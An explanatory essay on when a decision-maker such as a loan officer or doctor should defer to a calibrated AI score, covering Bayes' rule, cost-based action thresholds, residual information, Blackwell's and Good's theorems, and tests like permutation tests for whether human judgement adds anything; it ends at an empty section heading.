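# When to defer to an AI if you know nothing it does not: the decision rule, its conditions and its failures

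## The decision, the AI's estimate and three ways of deferring

Deferring to an AI means letting it settle a question that a person would otherwise settle by their own judgement. The choice of whether to defer arises whenever someone with a decision to make has seen an AI's estimate, whether that person is a doctor reading a scan, a judge with a risk score or a loan officer with an application. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists work on the problem, mostly using decision theory, the mathematical study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain.

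In the loan example, the officer has an application and an AI score, which is the probability the AI gives that the applicant will repay on time. The AI computed the score from the same application and from further records that she cannot see. Her own view of the applicant is less favourable than the score, and the question is whether it should count at all.

The answer depends on the source of her doubt, though most people would probably say yes because she has done the job for years and two opinions seem better than one. Everything she looked at also went into the score, so she may just be counting the applicant's short employment record a second time. She should drop her doubt in that case, but act on it if it comes from something the AI missed. Telling the two cases apart takes a few definitions.

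### The loan setting

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, put 149 US loan specialists, who averaged twelve years in the field, in roughly this position. Each saw part of a real application to Home Credit, a multinational lender: the loan amount and repayment instalment, the applicant's age, income and months in the current job, and credit scores from three outside sources. In most rounds they also saw the output of an AI model, which the researchers had trained on Home Credit's data on 300,000 applicants and their repayment outcomes. The model had every item the specialists had, and the researchers told them so in the instructions.

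After each application, the specialists estimated the chance that the applicant would pay on time and decided whether to approve the loan. They earned ten cents for every approved applicant who had repaid and ten cents for every denied applicant who had not.

The specialist's private evidence about a case, or the probability they would give before seeing the AI score, is their own reading.

### From prior to posterior

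The unknown outcome is whether the applicant repays. The officer learns this only after she has decided, and only if she approves the loan.

Her prior is the probability of repayment before she looks at anything specific to the applicant. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's pool it was 66%, or about 200 of every 300 applicants. A signal is an observation that is either more common or less common among people who repay than among people who don't. Her own reading and the AI score are both signals. The posterior is the probability of repayment after she has taken a signal into account.

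Bayes' rule gives the step from prior to posterior, and it is easiest to use in odds. Odds are the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of its opposite, so a two-thirds chance is odds of 2 to 1. The rule then reads:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) defines the likelihood ratio as the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose that 60% of the applicants who repay have held their job for a long time, against 30% of those who don't repay. The ratio is 2, so for an applicant with long employment the odds of repayment double from 2:1 to 4:1, and the posterior probability is 80%. Counting applicants gives the same answer, since 120 of the 200 repayers and 30 of the 100 non-repayers have long employment,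 and 120 out of 150 is 80%. Of the 150 applicants without long employment, 80 repay, or 53%.

A second signal multiplies the odds again, but its likelihood ratio has to come from applicants who share the first signal. If the AI has used the employment record, the officer cannot take its score and then double the odds because the applicant has held a job for ten years. She would need to know how common long employment is among repayers and among non-repayers *with that same AI score*. The ratio of those two rates may well be 1. If it is 1 for everything in her own reading, she has no residual information, and her best decision depends only on the AI score and the stakes.

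### The action threshold

The right choice depends on the stakes as well as the probability. In a yes-or-no decision, the stakes affect the choice through a single number.

Let $B$ be the benefit of approving a loan that the applicant repays and $C$ the cost of approving one that the applicant does not repay. Denying brings nothing either way. If the probability of repayment is $p$, approval is worth $pB - (1-p)C$ on average, and the officer should approve when this is at least zero. Rearranged, that means approving when

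$$p \geq \frac{C}{C+B}$$

The right-hand side is the action threshold, which is the cost of a false approval divided by the sum of that cost and the benefit of a correct one. When the cost and benefit are equal, the threshold is 50%. This was the right threshold for Dreyfuss and Hoong's specialists, who earned ten cents for either a correct approval or a correct denial. A bank that loses $300 on a bad loan and earns $100 on a good one has a threshold of 300/400, or 75%. It should turn away an applicant with a 70% chance of repaying, although most such applicants would repay. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a similar example in which it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

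The stakes can also change from one case to the next. In Elkan's card example, the bank earns 2% on an honest purchase and loses the full amount on a fraudulent one. It gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent purchase and loses $20 by refusing an honest one, because that annoys the customer. On those figures, the bank should approve a $100 purchase only if it is at least about 85% likely to be legitimate, and a $1,000 purchase only if it is at least about 96% likely to be. The bank may therefore be right to approve one purchase and refuse the other on the same AI score.

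Elkan also warns against measuring gains and losses from different baselines. A German credit dataset comes with a cost table that charges the bank 5 for lending to a bad customer and 1 for refusing a good one. He objects that the table's baselines are inconsistent, because the bank has the same cash after a refusal whoever the customer was. He recommends measuring every gain and loss from the bank's position before the decision. Here the error makes the totals wrong but doesn't change the threshold for lending, which is a 5/6 (83%) chance that the customer is good under either method. Counting the same profit twice, as a gain when the bank approves a good customer and as a loss when it refuses one, is more dangerous. It lowers the threshold to 5/7 (71%), so the bank starts lending to people it should refuse.

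Medicine has used the same reasoning for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for a doctor who can also order a test. One separates withholding treatment from testing, and the other separates testing from treating without a test. For the loan officer, the equivalent of ordering a test is requesting another document.

### Calibration

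The threshold is only useful if the AI's scores are calibrated, meaning that they match frequencies. If 1,000 applicants each have a score of 80%, for example, 800 of them repay. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) defines calibration for weather forecasters, who are calibrated if it rains on, say, 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain.

Calibration is a weaker property than it sounds. Dawid noted that a forecaster who gave the long-run frequency of rain every day would be calibrated. So would an AI that gave every loan applicant the overall rate of 66%, but it would be no help in choosing among them. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) points out that two calibrated forecasts can differ for the same day, with one at 60% and the other at 30%. This is possible because each forecast groups that day with a different set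 of other days. A calibrated 80% for a loan applicant likewise describes the group of applicants who get that score.

Calibration lets a decision-maker put the score straight into the threshold formula. In Gopalan and Hu's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day means a loss of 0.1 and being without one in the rain means a loss of 0.9, so the threshold is a 10% chance of rain. Someone who relies on the forecast alone should use that threshold with any calibrated forecast, even one far from the best possible. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) distinguishes decision-makers who have no information beyond the model's from those who do, and a calibrated probability is enough by itself to make the prediction safe to act on only for the first group.

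### The value of information

Whether a signal is worth having depends on the decision. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of information as the expected loss from the best decision made without the signal, minus the expected loss from the best decisions made with it. This value is never negative, because someone who uses signals optimally can always ignore one. Real people can do worse with a signal than without it because they can use it poorly.

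If the bank with the 75% threshold knows only the prior of 67%, it refuses everybody and earns nothing. If it can also see who has long employment, it lends to the 150 applicants whose probability of repayment is 80%, earning $100 on each of the 120 who repay and losing $300 on each of the 30 who default. That makes $3,000 over 300 applications, so the signal is worth $10 per application. If the bank instead gained or lost $100 on each loan, the threshold would fall to 50%, and it would approve both the applicants at 80% and those at 53%, as it would have done without the signal. The signal would then be worth nothing, even though it predicts repayment just as well as before.

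The National Academies make the same point about an exercise test for a patient who is already likely to have the disease. An abnormal result puts the probability of disease at 98% and a normal one at 76%. A doctor who would treat at either probability has no reason to run the test for diagnosis.

For a person who already has one signal, the value of a second is what it adds to the first. Amin and colleagues call this the marginal value and compute it for the AI, as the value of both signals together minus the value of the human's information alone. The loan officer already has the AI score, so she wants the marginal value of her own reading, which is the value of both together minus the value of the score alone. This difference is zero if she has no residual information. It is also zero if her reading shifts the probability a little but never moves an applicant across the threshold.

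### Three ways of deferring

"Deferring to the AI" can mean at least three things. The officer can adopt the AI's probability as her own estimate and then decide based on her own stakes. She can follow its recommended action, approving the loan when the output is "approve". Or she, or more often her employer, can hand over the decision, so that the output takes effect without anyone reviewing the case. The three are easy to confuse because in many cases they lead to the same decision about the loan.

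Adopting the AI's probability and following its recommendation can lead to different decisions when the recommendation reflects someone else's stakes. Suppose the AI score is 60% and the software turns any score above 50% into "approve". An officer at the bank with the 75% threshold will deny the loan if she adopts the probability and approve it if she follows the recommendation. This situation is common. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, part of the documentation for the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives 0.5 as the default cut-off for turning probabilities into labels and warns that this default is most likely not optimal for the task.

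An officer can also follow the AI's recommendation but keep her own probability. If the threshold is 50%, the AI score is 60% and she privately thinks 90%, she approves, as recommended. But if she must then set the interest rate, the gap between 60% and 90% matters a great deal, and she has not deferred on the probability. Dreyfuss and Hoong asked separately about the chance and the decision, which distinguishes deferring on the probability from following the recommendation. In some of their rounds, the specialists could not adopt the AI's number because the screen showed only whether the score was above or below a fixed cut-off.

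Handing over the decision is different even from following every recommendation. American mortgage lenders use automated systems from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from them, to sort applications into categories such as "Approve/Eligible" and "Refer". According to Dreyfuss and Hoong, the lender must still verify the borrower's documents and approve the loan itself, and it remains liable if it sells on a loan that breaks the rules, even if the system's output was "Approve". A loan officer who has followed the system's recommendations for a year can therefore still refuse a loan when she finds a forged payslip. If the lender had handed over the decision, as many do for credit cards and car loans, the loan would have gone through.

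A person can delegate decisions one case at a time or all at once. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) treats these as separate problems. When delegating case by case, the person sees the available signal about a case before choosing who should handle it. When delegating all cases at once, they commit beforehand to a system that is fully automated or one that includes a human. Either way, the AI's decisions reflect its preferences as well as its information. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models a person who can act alone, obtain a signal and then choose, or delegate to a generative AI. In that model, delegating causes a loss partly because the AI is biased relative to what would suit the average person, and partly because it doesn't tailor its action to the person who delegated. A cautious lender that delegates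 its applications to a system built for an average lender incurs the second kind of loss even if all the system's probabilities are correct.

### The order of the checks

The stakes come first because without an action threshold nobody can tell which disagreements with the AI matter. The remaining questions go from the individual case to the organisation. An officer can at least begin on the first three questions herself, but the others need records of many decisions, which her employer holds.

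1. Does the own reading still change the probability of the outcome for someone who already has the AI score?
2. Is the AI score calibrated for cases like this one, especially near the action threshold?
3. Who chose what the AI's output reveals, and do they want what the person acting on it wants? (Economists study such choices under the name of information design.)
4. In practice, do the people using the score give it too little weight, or too much?
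5. Would the AI do better deciding alone?
6. If a person must keep the final say, what should that person see?

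## Why evidence that adds nothing should not change the decision

If the loan officer has the AI score and no residual information, her own reading should not affect her decision, however experienced or confident she is. The proof is short, but the result is harder to apply because other situations are easily mistaken for this one, especially when a person is merely less accurate than the AI.

### The condition and the proof

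Write $s$ for the AI score, $r$ for the officer's own reading and $\pi(s, r)$ for the probability of repayment given both. Dreyfuss and Hoong define no residual information by the condition

$$\pi(s, r) = \pi(s, r') \quad \text{for all } r \text{ and } r'$$

In other words, if the officer sorts all the applicants with a score of 70% into those she likes and those she doesn't, the same share of each group repays. Dreyfuss and Hoong infer that the best decisions "should rely entirely on the AI". They present this as an intuition, and the proof follows.

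1. The probability given the score alone, $\pi(s)$, is an average of $\pi(s, r)$ over all the readings that occur with that score. If those values are all the same, each of them equals the average, so $\pi(s, r) = \pi(s)$.
2. Approving is worth $\pi(s)B - (1-\pi(s))C$ on average, and denying is worth nothing. The reading $r$ appears in neither, so the best action for a given score is the same whatever the officer thinks of the applicant.
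3. Any rule that uses the reading, even one that tosses a coin, picks some action for each combination of score and reading. That action is worth at most as much as the best action for the score. The same holds on average over all applicants, so no rule that uses the reading can beat the best rule that ignores it.

The argument also covers choices among more than two actions, such as several interest rates. In the yes-or-no case it gives the price of an override, where $t$ is the action threshold:

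$$\text{average loss from an override} = (B + C)\,|\pi(s) - t|$$

Overriding a score close to the threshold therefore costs little, and overriding one far from it costs a lot.

The proof holds even if the score is miscalibrated. If only 70% of the applicants with a score of 90% repay, the officer should act on 70%, but that figure still depends on the score alone. However, the proof assumes that her reading has no bearing on the stakes. If she notices that the applicant wants to borrow twice the usual sum, she may have a good reason to change her decision even if she has learned nothing about the chance of repayment.

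She must also see the score itself. If the screen shows only "above 50%", her reading can still change the probability, because it is evidence of where in that range the score lies. This doesn't affect the decision if the cut-off is the AI-only threshold, the score above which someone who knew only the score should approve. Every possible score is then above the threshold, so her probability, which is an average of those scores, is too. But if the screen shows only "above 30%" and the threshold is 50%, an unfavourable reading could lower the probability below 50% and rightly lead her to deny.

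The condition is met if the AI score is the correct probability given facts that include everything the officer knows. Dreyfuss and Hoong think this is becoming common. They point to lenders such as Upstart and Zest AI, whose models use hundreds of variables, and add that an AI could take a video of the interview as input. But their argument is about what an AI has access to, and an AI can have the employment record and use it poorly. An officer who reads the record properly would then have something to add.

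### An officer who adds nothing

Suppose an AI gives 60 of 100 loan applicants a 90% chance of repaying and the other 40 a 30% chance. The scores are calibrated, so 54 of the first group and 12 of the second repay, 66 in all. The threshold for approval is 50%, so someone who follows the AI approves the 60 and denies the 40. They are right about the 54 in the first group who repay and the 28 in the second who don't, which makes 82 correct decisions.

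An officer called Anna reads the same applications without seeing the scores and rates each one good or bad. Her rating falls on the same side as the AI score 80% of the time, and whether it does has nothing to do with whether the applicant repays.

Judged by itself, Anna's reading looks useful. Of the 56 applicants she gives a good reading, 81% repay, compared with 46% of the 44 she gives a bad one. But if she decides by her own reading, she is right in only 69.2 cases out of 100 on average.

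She loses the missing 12.8 correct decisions by disagreeing with the AI. She turns down 12 applicants with a score of 90%, which lowers her chance of being right about each from 90% to 10% and loses 9.6 correct decisions. She approves 8 with a score of 30%, which lowers her chance from 70% to 30% and loses the other 3.2. She would lose just as many if she saw the scores and overrode them whenever she disagreed.

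At the bank that gains $100 on a good loan and loses $300 on a bad one, following the AI earns $3,600 on the 100 applications and following Anna earns $1,440. Most of the difference here comes from the 8 approvals, which cost the bank $180 each on average, while each wrongly refused applicant with a score of 90% costs it $60.

Statisticians would call Anna's reading a garbled version of the score. Garbling a signal means adding noise that is unrelated to the outcome. Anyone could produce readings just like Anna's by taking the AI's category for each applicant and switching one in five at random. Any reading without residual information is likewise the score plus noise. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's numerical illustration, the AI signal has a standard deviation of 1, the human signal has a standard deviation of 1.25, and the correlation between them is 0.8 for a given outcome. The human signal therefore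 equals the AI's plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.75.

The idea goes back to the statistician David Blackwell. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* states his main result: one signal is at least as good as another for every rational decision-maker, whatever the stakes, exactly when adding randomness to the first can generate the second. Perez-Richet's *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* (2017) explains why by comparing what a person can achieve with each signal. Someone with the AI score could achieve any pattern of approvals and repayments that Anna could achieve with her reading, by adding the noise on purpose. Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* also shows that replacing all the raw data with the probabilities computed from them leaves the achievable results unchanged. An officer with no evidence of her own therefore loses nothing by seeing a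 single score instead of the hundreds of variables behind it.

### Less accurate than the AI, and still useful

Beth, another officer, gives a good sign to 75% of the applicants who repay and to 25% of those who don't, so she is right 75% of the time. Her signs are independent of the AI score given the outcome. For example, she gives a good sign to 75% of the applicants who repay, whether the AI scored them 90% or 30%.

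Beth is less accurate than the AI, which is right 82% of the time, but she can improve on it. Her good sign is three times as common among repayers as among non-repayers, so it triples the odds of repayment. A score of 30% means odds of 3 to 7, which the good sign raises to 9 to 7, or 56%. That is above the threshold, so she should approve. Her bad sign lowers a 90% score to 75%, which is still above the threshold, so it doesn't change the decision.

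| AI score | Own reading | Anna: applications | Anna: share repaid | Beth: applications | Beth: share repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | good | 48 | 90% | 42 | 96% |
| 90% | bad | 12 | 90% | 18 | 75% |
| 30% | good | 8 | 30% | 16 | 56% |
| 30% | bad | 32 | 30% | 24 | 12.5% |

The best use of Beth's signs is to approve the 16 applicants who have a low score but a good sign, and to follow the AI on the rest. Of those 16, 9 repay and 7 don't, so the total rises from 82 to 84.

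Both officers are often called "independent", but in different senses. Anna's reading is independent of the *outcome* once the score is known, while Beth's is independent of the *score* once the outcome is known. Beth's kind of independence almost always leaves residual information, because her likelihood ratio stays at 3 for every score. The no-residual condition requires a ratio of 1, which she would have only if her signs were unrelated to repayment in the first place.

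An officer's own record also can't show whether her signs add anything to the AI score. Imagine a garbled copy of the score that gives a good sign to about 89% of the applicants with a score of 90% and to about 11% of those with a score of 30%. It gives a good sign to 75% of repayers and 25% of non-repayers, exactly as Beth does, but it adds nothing to the score. Blackwell's theorem ranks the AI score above Beth's signs for someone who can have only one of them. It doesn't settle what her signs are worth to someone who has both, because that depends on whether her mistakes coincide with the AI's.

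Two signals that are each worthless alone can be valuable together. Amin and colleagues describe a very rare disease that a doctor should treat only above some probability, where neither the doctor's observations nor the AI's result can raise the probability that far alone. Suppose one patient in 100 has the disease, the threshold is 50%, and each finding is 20 times as common among the sick as among the healthy. One finding raises the probability to about 17%, and two independent findings raise it to about 80%. Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of the value the AI adds to the human's information to the AI's value alone can be any number from zero upwards. The proof still holds if the two signals are swapped, so the same is true of what a human adds to an AI.

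### Evidence too weak to cross the threshold

An officer can have residual information and still do best by following the AI. Suppose Beth were right only 60% of the time. Her good sign would raise a 30% score to 39%, and her bad sign would lower a 90% score to 86%. Neither change crosses 50%, so the decisions would be the same without her evidence.

When the threshold is 50%, a sign like Beth's that is right with probability $a$ can change the decision only if the AI's score is between $1-a$ and $a$. That range is 40% to 60% for a sign with 60% accuracy, and 25% to 75% for one with 75% accuracy. A moderately informed person can therefore change few decisions if the AI gives most applicants scores near 0% or 100%, but many if it often gives scores near the threshold.

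The value of Beth's signs also depends on the stakes. At the bank with the 75% threshold, her good sign raises a 30% score only to 56%, which is too low to approve. Her bad sign lowers a 90% score to exactly 75%, where approving and denying are equally good. With these two scores, the same signs that gained two correct decisions in 100 have no value to this bank.

Weak evidence can add up, though. Three good signs would together raise a 30% score to 59% if each were right 60% of the time and, given the outcome, they were independent of each other and of the score. An officer who dismissed each sign as too weak to matter would make the wrong decision.

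### The duty to use all one's evidence

Following the proof seems to violate the principle that people should condition their degrees of belief on their total evidence, as Schurz puts it in *The requirement of total evidence*. Anna's reading is evidence, so an officer who sets it aside appears to be ignoring something she knows.

The best-known defence of the principle is a three-page note from 1967 by the statistician I. J. Good. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out his proof. Good was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence.

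Good's answer compares choosing now with making a free observation and then choosing. Someone who chooses now has to pick one action for every possible result of the observation. Someone who looks first can pick the best action for each result separately. If $f(j, k)$ is what action $j$ contributes to the expected payoff when the result is $k$, then

$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\geq\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$$

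The left side of the inequality is the value of looking at the evidence before choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The inequality proves that information never has negative value for someone who uses it optimally.

For the 40 applications with a score of 30%, looking improves Beth's decisions but not Anna's. Denying all of them without looking gives 28 correct decisions. If Beth looks, she approves the 16 with good signs and is right about 9, then denies the other 24 and is right about 21, for a total of 30. If Anna looks, denial is still the better choice for both of her piles, with 5.6 correct decisions in one and 22.4 in the other, so the total is still 28.

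Torsell explains that Good's inequality is strict unless the same actions are best after every possible result. That exception applies to Anna, so the theorem and the no-residual result agree about her. She can follow the principle fully by conditioning on her reading, and her probability will still be the 90% or 30% she started with. An example from the logician Janina Hosiasson, who anticipated part of Good's argument in 1931, makes this clearer. A card lies face down, and the chance that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. Then someone notices a mark on its back and knows that only 1/5 of the marked cards are court cards, so the probability falls to 1/5. If 3/13 of the marked cards had been court cards, the mark would not have changed the probability, and ignoring it would not have made a player's bets any worse.

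Good also considered the objection that his argument justified only gathering new evidence, while the principle is about evidence a person already has. He replied that existing evidence is like a record, and that consulting it is itself an observation. Both versions of the argument apply only when looking takes almost no time, effort or money. If Anna needs twenty minutes per application, Good's theorem gives her no reason to spend them.

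There may also be reasons to leave out evidence that does matter. Schurz discusses an apparent conflict between the requirement of total evidence and anti-discrimination rules, for instance over information about an applicant's sex. A lender that excludes such information for the sake of fairness may lose accuracy, whereas Anna's employer loses none by excluding her reading.

### Does an authority's view replace one's own reasons?

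Epistemologists have a related dispute about whether a person who knows that someone else is better placed to answer a question should still weigh her own reasons. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that a legitimate authority's instructions replace some of a person's own reasons for acting, so she shouldn't weigh both. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief, arguing that the fact that an authority believes something replaces one's own reasons for and against it. Philosophers call this preemption. Jennifer Lackey and Christoph Jäger, among others, reject it and hold that an expert's opinion is strong evidence to be weighed with the rest of what one knows.

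A common argument for preemption appeals to track records. If the authority is right more often than I am, I match its record by always following it, and whenever I go my own way I exchange its record for my worse one. This is correct for Anna, who loses something with every override. But Beth could make 84 correct decisions by weighing the AI's judgment together with her own, and the argument compares only the AI's 82 with her 75. The AI's greater reliability therefore justifies dropping my own reasons only with a further premise, such as that they contain no residual information. With that premise, preemption and weighing lead to the same decisions, since someone who weighs Anna's reading correctly gives it a weight of zero.

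Lackey's main worry is blind trust. If the authority's view has replaced all my reasons, I have no way to notice when it is badly wrong. Suppose that one loan file in ten contains another applicant's records by chance, and that an officer can tell from the name on the payslip. Applicants with mixed-up files repay 66% of the time, just like everyone else, but their AI scores are meaningless. Of the 40 applicants with a score of 30%, about 4 have the wrong file, and approving them is right 66% of the time. The payslip is therefore residual information, though it would seem useless if we checked only whether it predicts repayment.

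A defender of preemption can accept this by saying that the authority replaces only a person's reasons about the question itself, not her reasons for trusting the authority. This amendment seems sensible, but it is a large concession in practice, because an experienced officer can rarely tell which kind of reason is behind her doubts. She may feel that a score is too high without knowing whether she doubts the applicant or the AI.

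Jäger adds that someone who adopts an expert's conclusion may have a true belief without understanding why it is true. This doesn't affect which loans Anna should approve, but it matters when she has to justify a refusal. Dreyfuss and Hoong observe that lenders are in a weaker position against discrimination claims when they can't give a rationale a human could defend.

### Experts that are unsure of themselves

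So far the officer has known what a score implies about repayment. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) ask what deference requires when the expert is "modest", meaning not certain that its own opinions are the ones to follow. Their experts can be people, bodies of evidence or objective chances.

Under the traditional principle, Reflection, a person should adopt whatever probability the expert turns out to have. This fails for modest experts. Suppose there are two possible states of the world, and the expert gives the first a probability of 70% if it is the actual one and 40% if it isn't. Anyone who knows this and learns that the expert's probability is 70% can infer that the first state is actual, so she should be certain of it instead of adopting the 70%.

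Under New Reflection, a popular repair, a person should adopt the opinion the expert would have *after learning* that its opinion is the expert one. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too weak. An expert might always give a probability of 20% to whichever of two states is actual. A person who is undecided between the states can satisfy New Reflection with respect to this expert, yet she would lose every even-money bet on them if she let it choose her side.

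They propose instead that deferring to an expert means preferring, for every decision, to use the expert's probabilities rather than your own. They call this Value and prove it equivalent to a condition on beliefs called Total Trust, which says that if you learn the expert's estimate of any quantity is at least some number, your own estimate should be at least that number too. Value is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than your own on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

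Value also limits an expert's self-doubt, which may move its opinion towards the alternatives it takes seriously but not past them. Each opinion the expert might have must be a weighted average of the other candidate opinions and what it would think if it learned that this opinion was the right one. The expert that gives 20% to the actual state fails. If told that its opinion was the right one, it would give that state 100%. The other candidate opinion gives it 80%, and no average of 100% and 80% is 20%. An expert that gives the first state 90% when the first state is actual and 20% when the second is actual passes, since 90% lies between 20% and 100%.

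Value is a weaker relation than no residual information, because it compares the expert's judgement with what a person would do without hearing it. Dorst and colleagues say that most real deference is limited to certain questions, and an example of theirs carries over to loans. An AI is certain of repayment for a quarter of applicants and certain of default for another quarter, and it is right about both. It gives the other half a score of 60%, but only 50% of them repay. A bank that gains $45 on a good loan and loses $55 on a bad one should lend only if the chance of repayment is above 55%. Without the AI, it would refuse everyone and earn nothing. It would earn $8.75 per application if it let the AI's probabilities decide, and $11.25 if it looked at the scores and treated 60% as 50%.

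Whether a person should defer in this sense also depends on what she has already seen. Before looking at an application, Beth should prefer the AI's decision to her own. If she has seen a good sign and must either act on it or hand the case to the AI without seeing its decision, she should keep the case, because approving all 58 such applicants is right 49.5 times on average and the AI is right 47.5 times. After a bad sign she should hand the case over, because on average the AI decides 34.5 of those 42 cases correctly and she would decide 25.5 correctly. Anna should hand over every case, whatever her reading.

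## Testing whether your own evidence adds anything

Anna's reading of an application was a noisy copy of the AI score and Beth's contained something new, but the two officers would probably feel equally sure. Their employer can tell them apart by having each officer write down her probability of repayment before she sees the AI score. Once the outcomes are known, the employer checks whether her probability still predicts repayment among applicants with the same score. If it does, she has residual information.

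The officer should write first because the AI's output can change what people do as well as what they know. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail decisions made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. Lenient recommendations by themselves increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, perhaps because judges take less of the blame for a mistake when they follow a recommendation. Such a judge may follow the algorithm even when she disagrees with it, and a test based on her decisions would then understate what she knows.

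### Why accuracy figures don't settle the question

An employer can't tell from accuracy rates alone whether its officers add anything to the AI score. An officer with Beth's 75% accuracy could be adding information or just repeating the score. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) shows that an expert can be much less accurate than the AI and still know something that no algorithm trained on the AI's data could learn.

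Knowing that both parties are calibrated doesn't help either. Suppose two lenders each have 100 applicants, an AI and an officer, with these results:

| AI score | Officer's probability | Applicants | Repaid at lender 1 | Repaid at lender 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 | 10 |

At each lender, 40 of the 50 applicants with an AI score of 80% repay, and so do 20 of the 50 with a score of 40%. The same is true of the officer's probabilities. With a threshold of 50%, the AI and the officer would each make 70 correct decisions alone.

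Suppose each lender averages the two probabilities, or follows whichever party is more confident. Under either rule, each lender approves the 20 applicants on whom the AI and the officer disagree. Lender 2 then makes 80 correct decisions, but lender 1 makes only 60, fewer than either party would make alone. Lender 1 could also reach 80 by refusing those 20 applicants. To know that, it needs data on how disagreements turn out, which neither party's own record contains.

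Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider every fixed rule that turns calibrated probabilities from two or more parties into a yes or no. They prove that a rule that is never less accurate than the *least* accurate party must essentially always follow the same party. Averaging, majority voting and following the most confident party can therefore all be less accurate than the least accurate party.

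The theorem makes one exception, for a party that gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. If such a party is calibrated, it is always right when it is certain, and no further information can change that. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest giving one party the decision and letting the other correct only obvious errors. A loan officer who finds a forged payslip might qualify for this exception. One who is 95% sure that an applicant will repay would not, because among the applicants she rates this way, those the AI would refuse may be much worse risks.

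This worst-case result means that nobody can promise averaging will work without knowing more, not that it usually fails. Beth improved on the AI because her errors were unrelated to the AI's, but a lender can't assume that of officers who read the same applications as the AI. The lender has to collect data on the officers' and the AI's predictions for the same cases.

### Comparing applicants with the same score

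The data need only one row per applicant, with the AI score $s$, the officer's reading $r$ and the outcome. The quickest test is a regression that predicts repayment from both:

$$\log \text{odds of repayment} = a + b \cdot \log \text{odds}(s) + c \cdot r$$

Let $r$ be 1 for a good reading and −1 for a bad one. Then $c$ is zero for Anna and about 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3, for Beth, because her good reading triples the odds of repayment and her bad reading divides them by three. A lender can estimate each officer's $c$ from its records, with a margin of error, and an officer whose estimate is clearly above zero has residual information.

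The regression can go wrong if the equation doesn't fit the AI's scores. Suppose applicants with very high scores repay less often than the equation predicts. An officer's readings usually rise and fall with the score, so they may partly correct for the poor fit, and $c$ will then differ from zero even if she knows nothing new.

A safer method is to sort the applicants into narrow score bands and compare good and bad readings within each band. Suppose a band is too wide, with half its applicants scoring 60% and half 80%. An officer who, like Anna, has only a noisy copy of the score might give a good reading to 80% of the higher group and 20% of the lower. Then 76% of the applicants with good readings will repay, against 64% of those with bad ones, and this gap of 12 percentage points comes entirely from the width of the band.

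### Swapping judgements between matched cases

Alur and colleagues developed a permutation test that needs no equation. For the loan officer, it works like this:

1. Pair each applicant with another who has the same AI score, or as close to it as possible.
2. Count the officer's errors over all the pairs.
3. For each pair, toss a coin. If it lands heads, swap the officer's two readings and leave the outcomes where they are. Then count the errors again.
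4. Repeat the third step many times, for example 1,000.
5. Find the share of these shuffled versions that have fewer errors than the original, splitting ties at random. That share is, in effect, the p-value, the probability that an officer with no residual information would do this well by luck.

If her reading adds nothing to the score, the two applicants in a pair could just as easily have received each other's readings, so swapping the readings should improve her record as often as it worsens it. If her reading does add something, swapping will usually make her record worse.

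The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. Guidelines recommend the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for items such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent intervention or died within 30 days, and a discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor had to return in that time.

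The doctors did badly on simple accuracy, making the right decision 55% of the time. They admitted 86% of the patients, though only about 42% had one of these bad outcomes. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the patients with bad outcomes, compared with the doctors' 99%. A cut-off of 7 would have been right 79% of the time but missed more than a quarter of those patients.

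The permutation test nevertheless showed that the doctors knew something that wasn't in the score's inputs. The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine inputs. In most pairs, swapping the two decisions made no difference, for example because the doctors had admitted both patients. It made a difference in 44 pairs, and in 42 of those the doctors had admitted the patient with the bad outcome and sent the other one home. The p-value was below 0.001.

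The patients matched on all nine inputs, not just on the total score, so no algorithm using only those inputs could have replaced what the doctors knew. The test can't identify what that was. Alur and colleagues mention blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score doesn't include them, and they may be missing from the patient's record too, but a doctor can ask about them. Doctors might have less to add to an AI that read the full medical record than to a nine-item score.

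Using the test elsewhere is difficult for two reasons. First, it assumes that the human's judgement doesn't affect the outcome, but admitting a patient could lead to an intervention that changes it. The hospitals reduced this problem by having a different specialist choose the intervention. Second, if the AI uses hundreds of variables, hardly any two cases will match on all of them. The lender can then match on the AI score alone, which tests whether the officer adds anything to that particular AI.

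### How many decisions the reading changes

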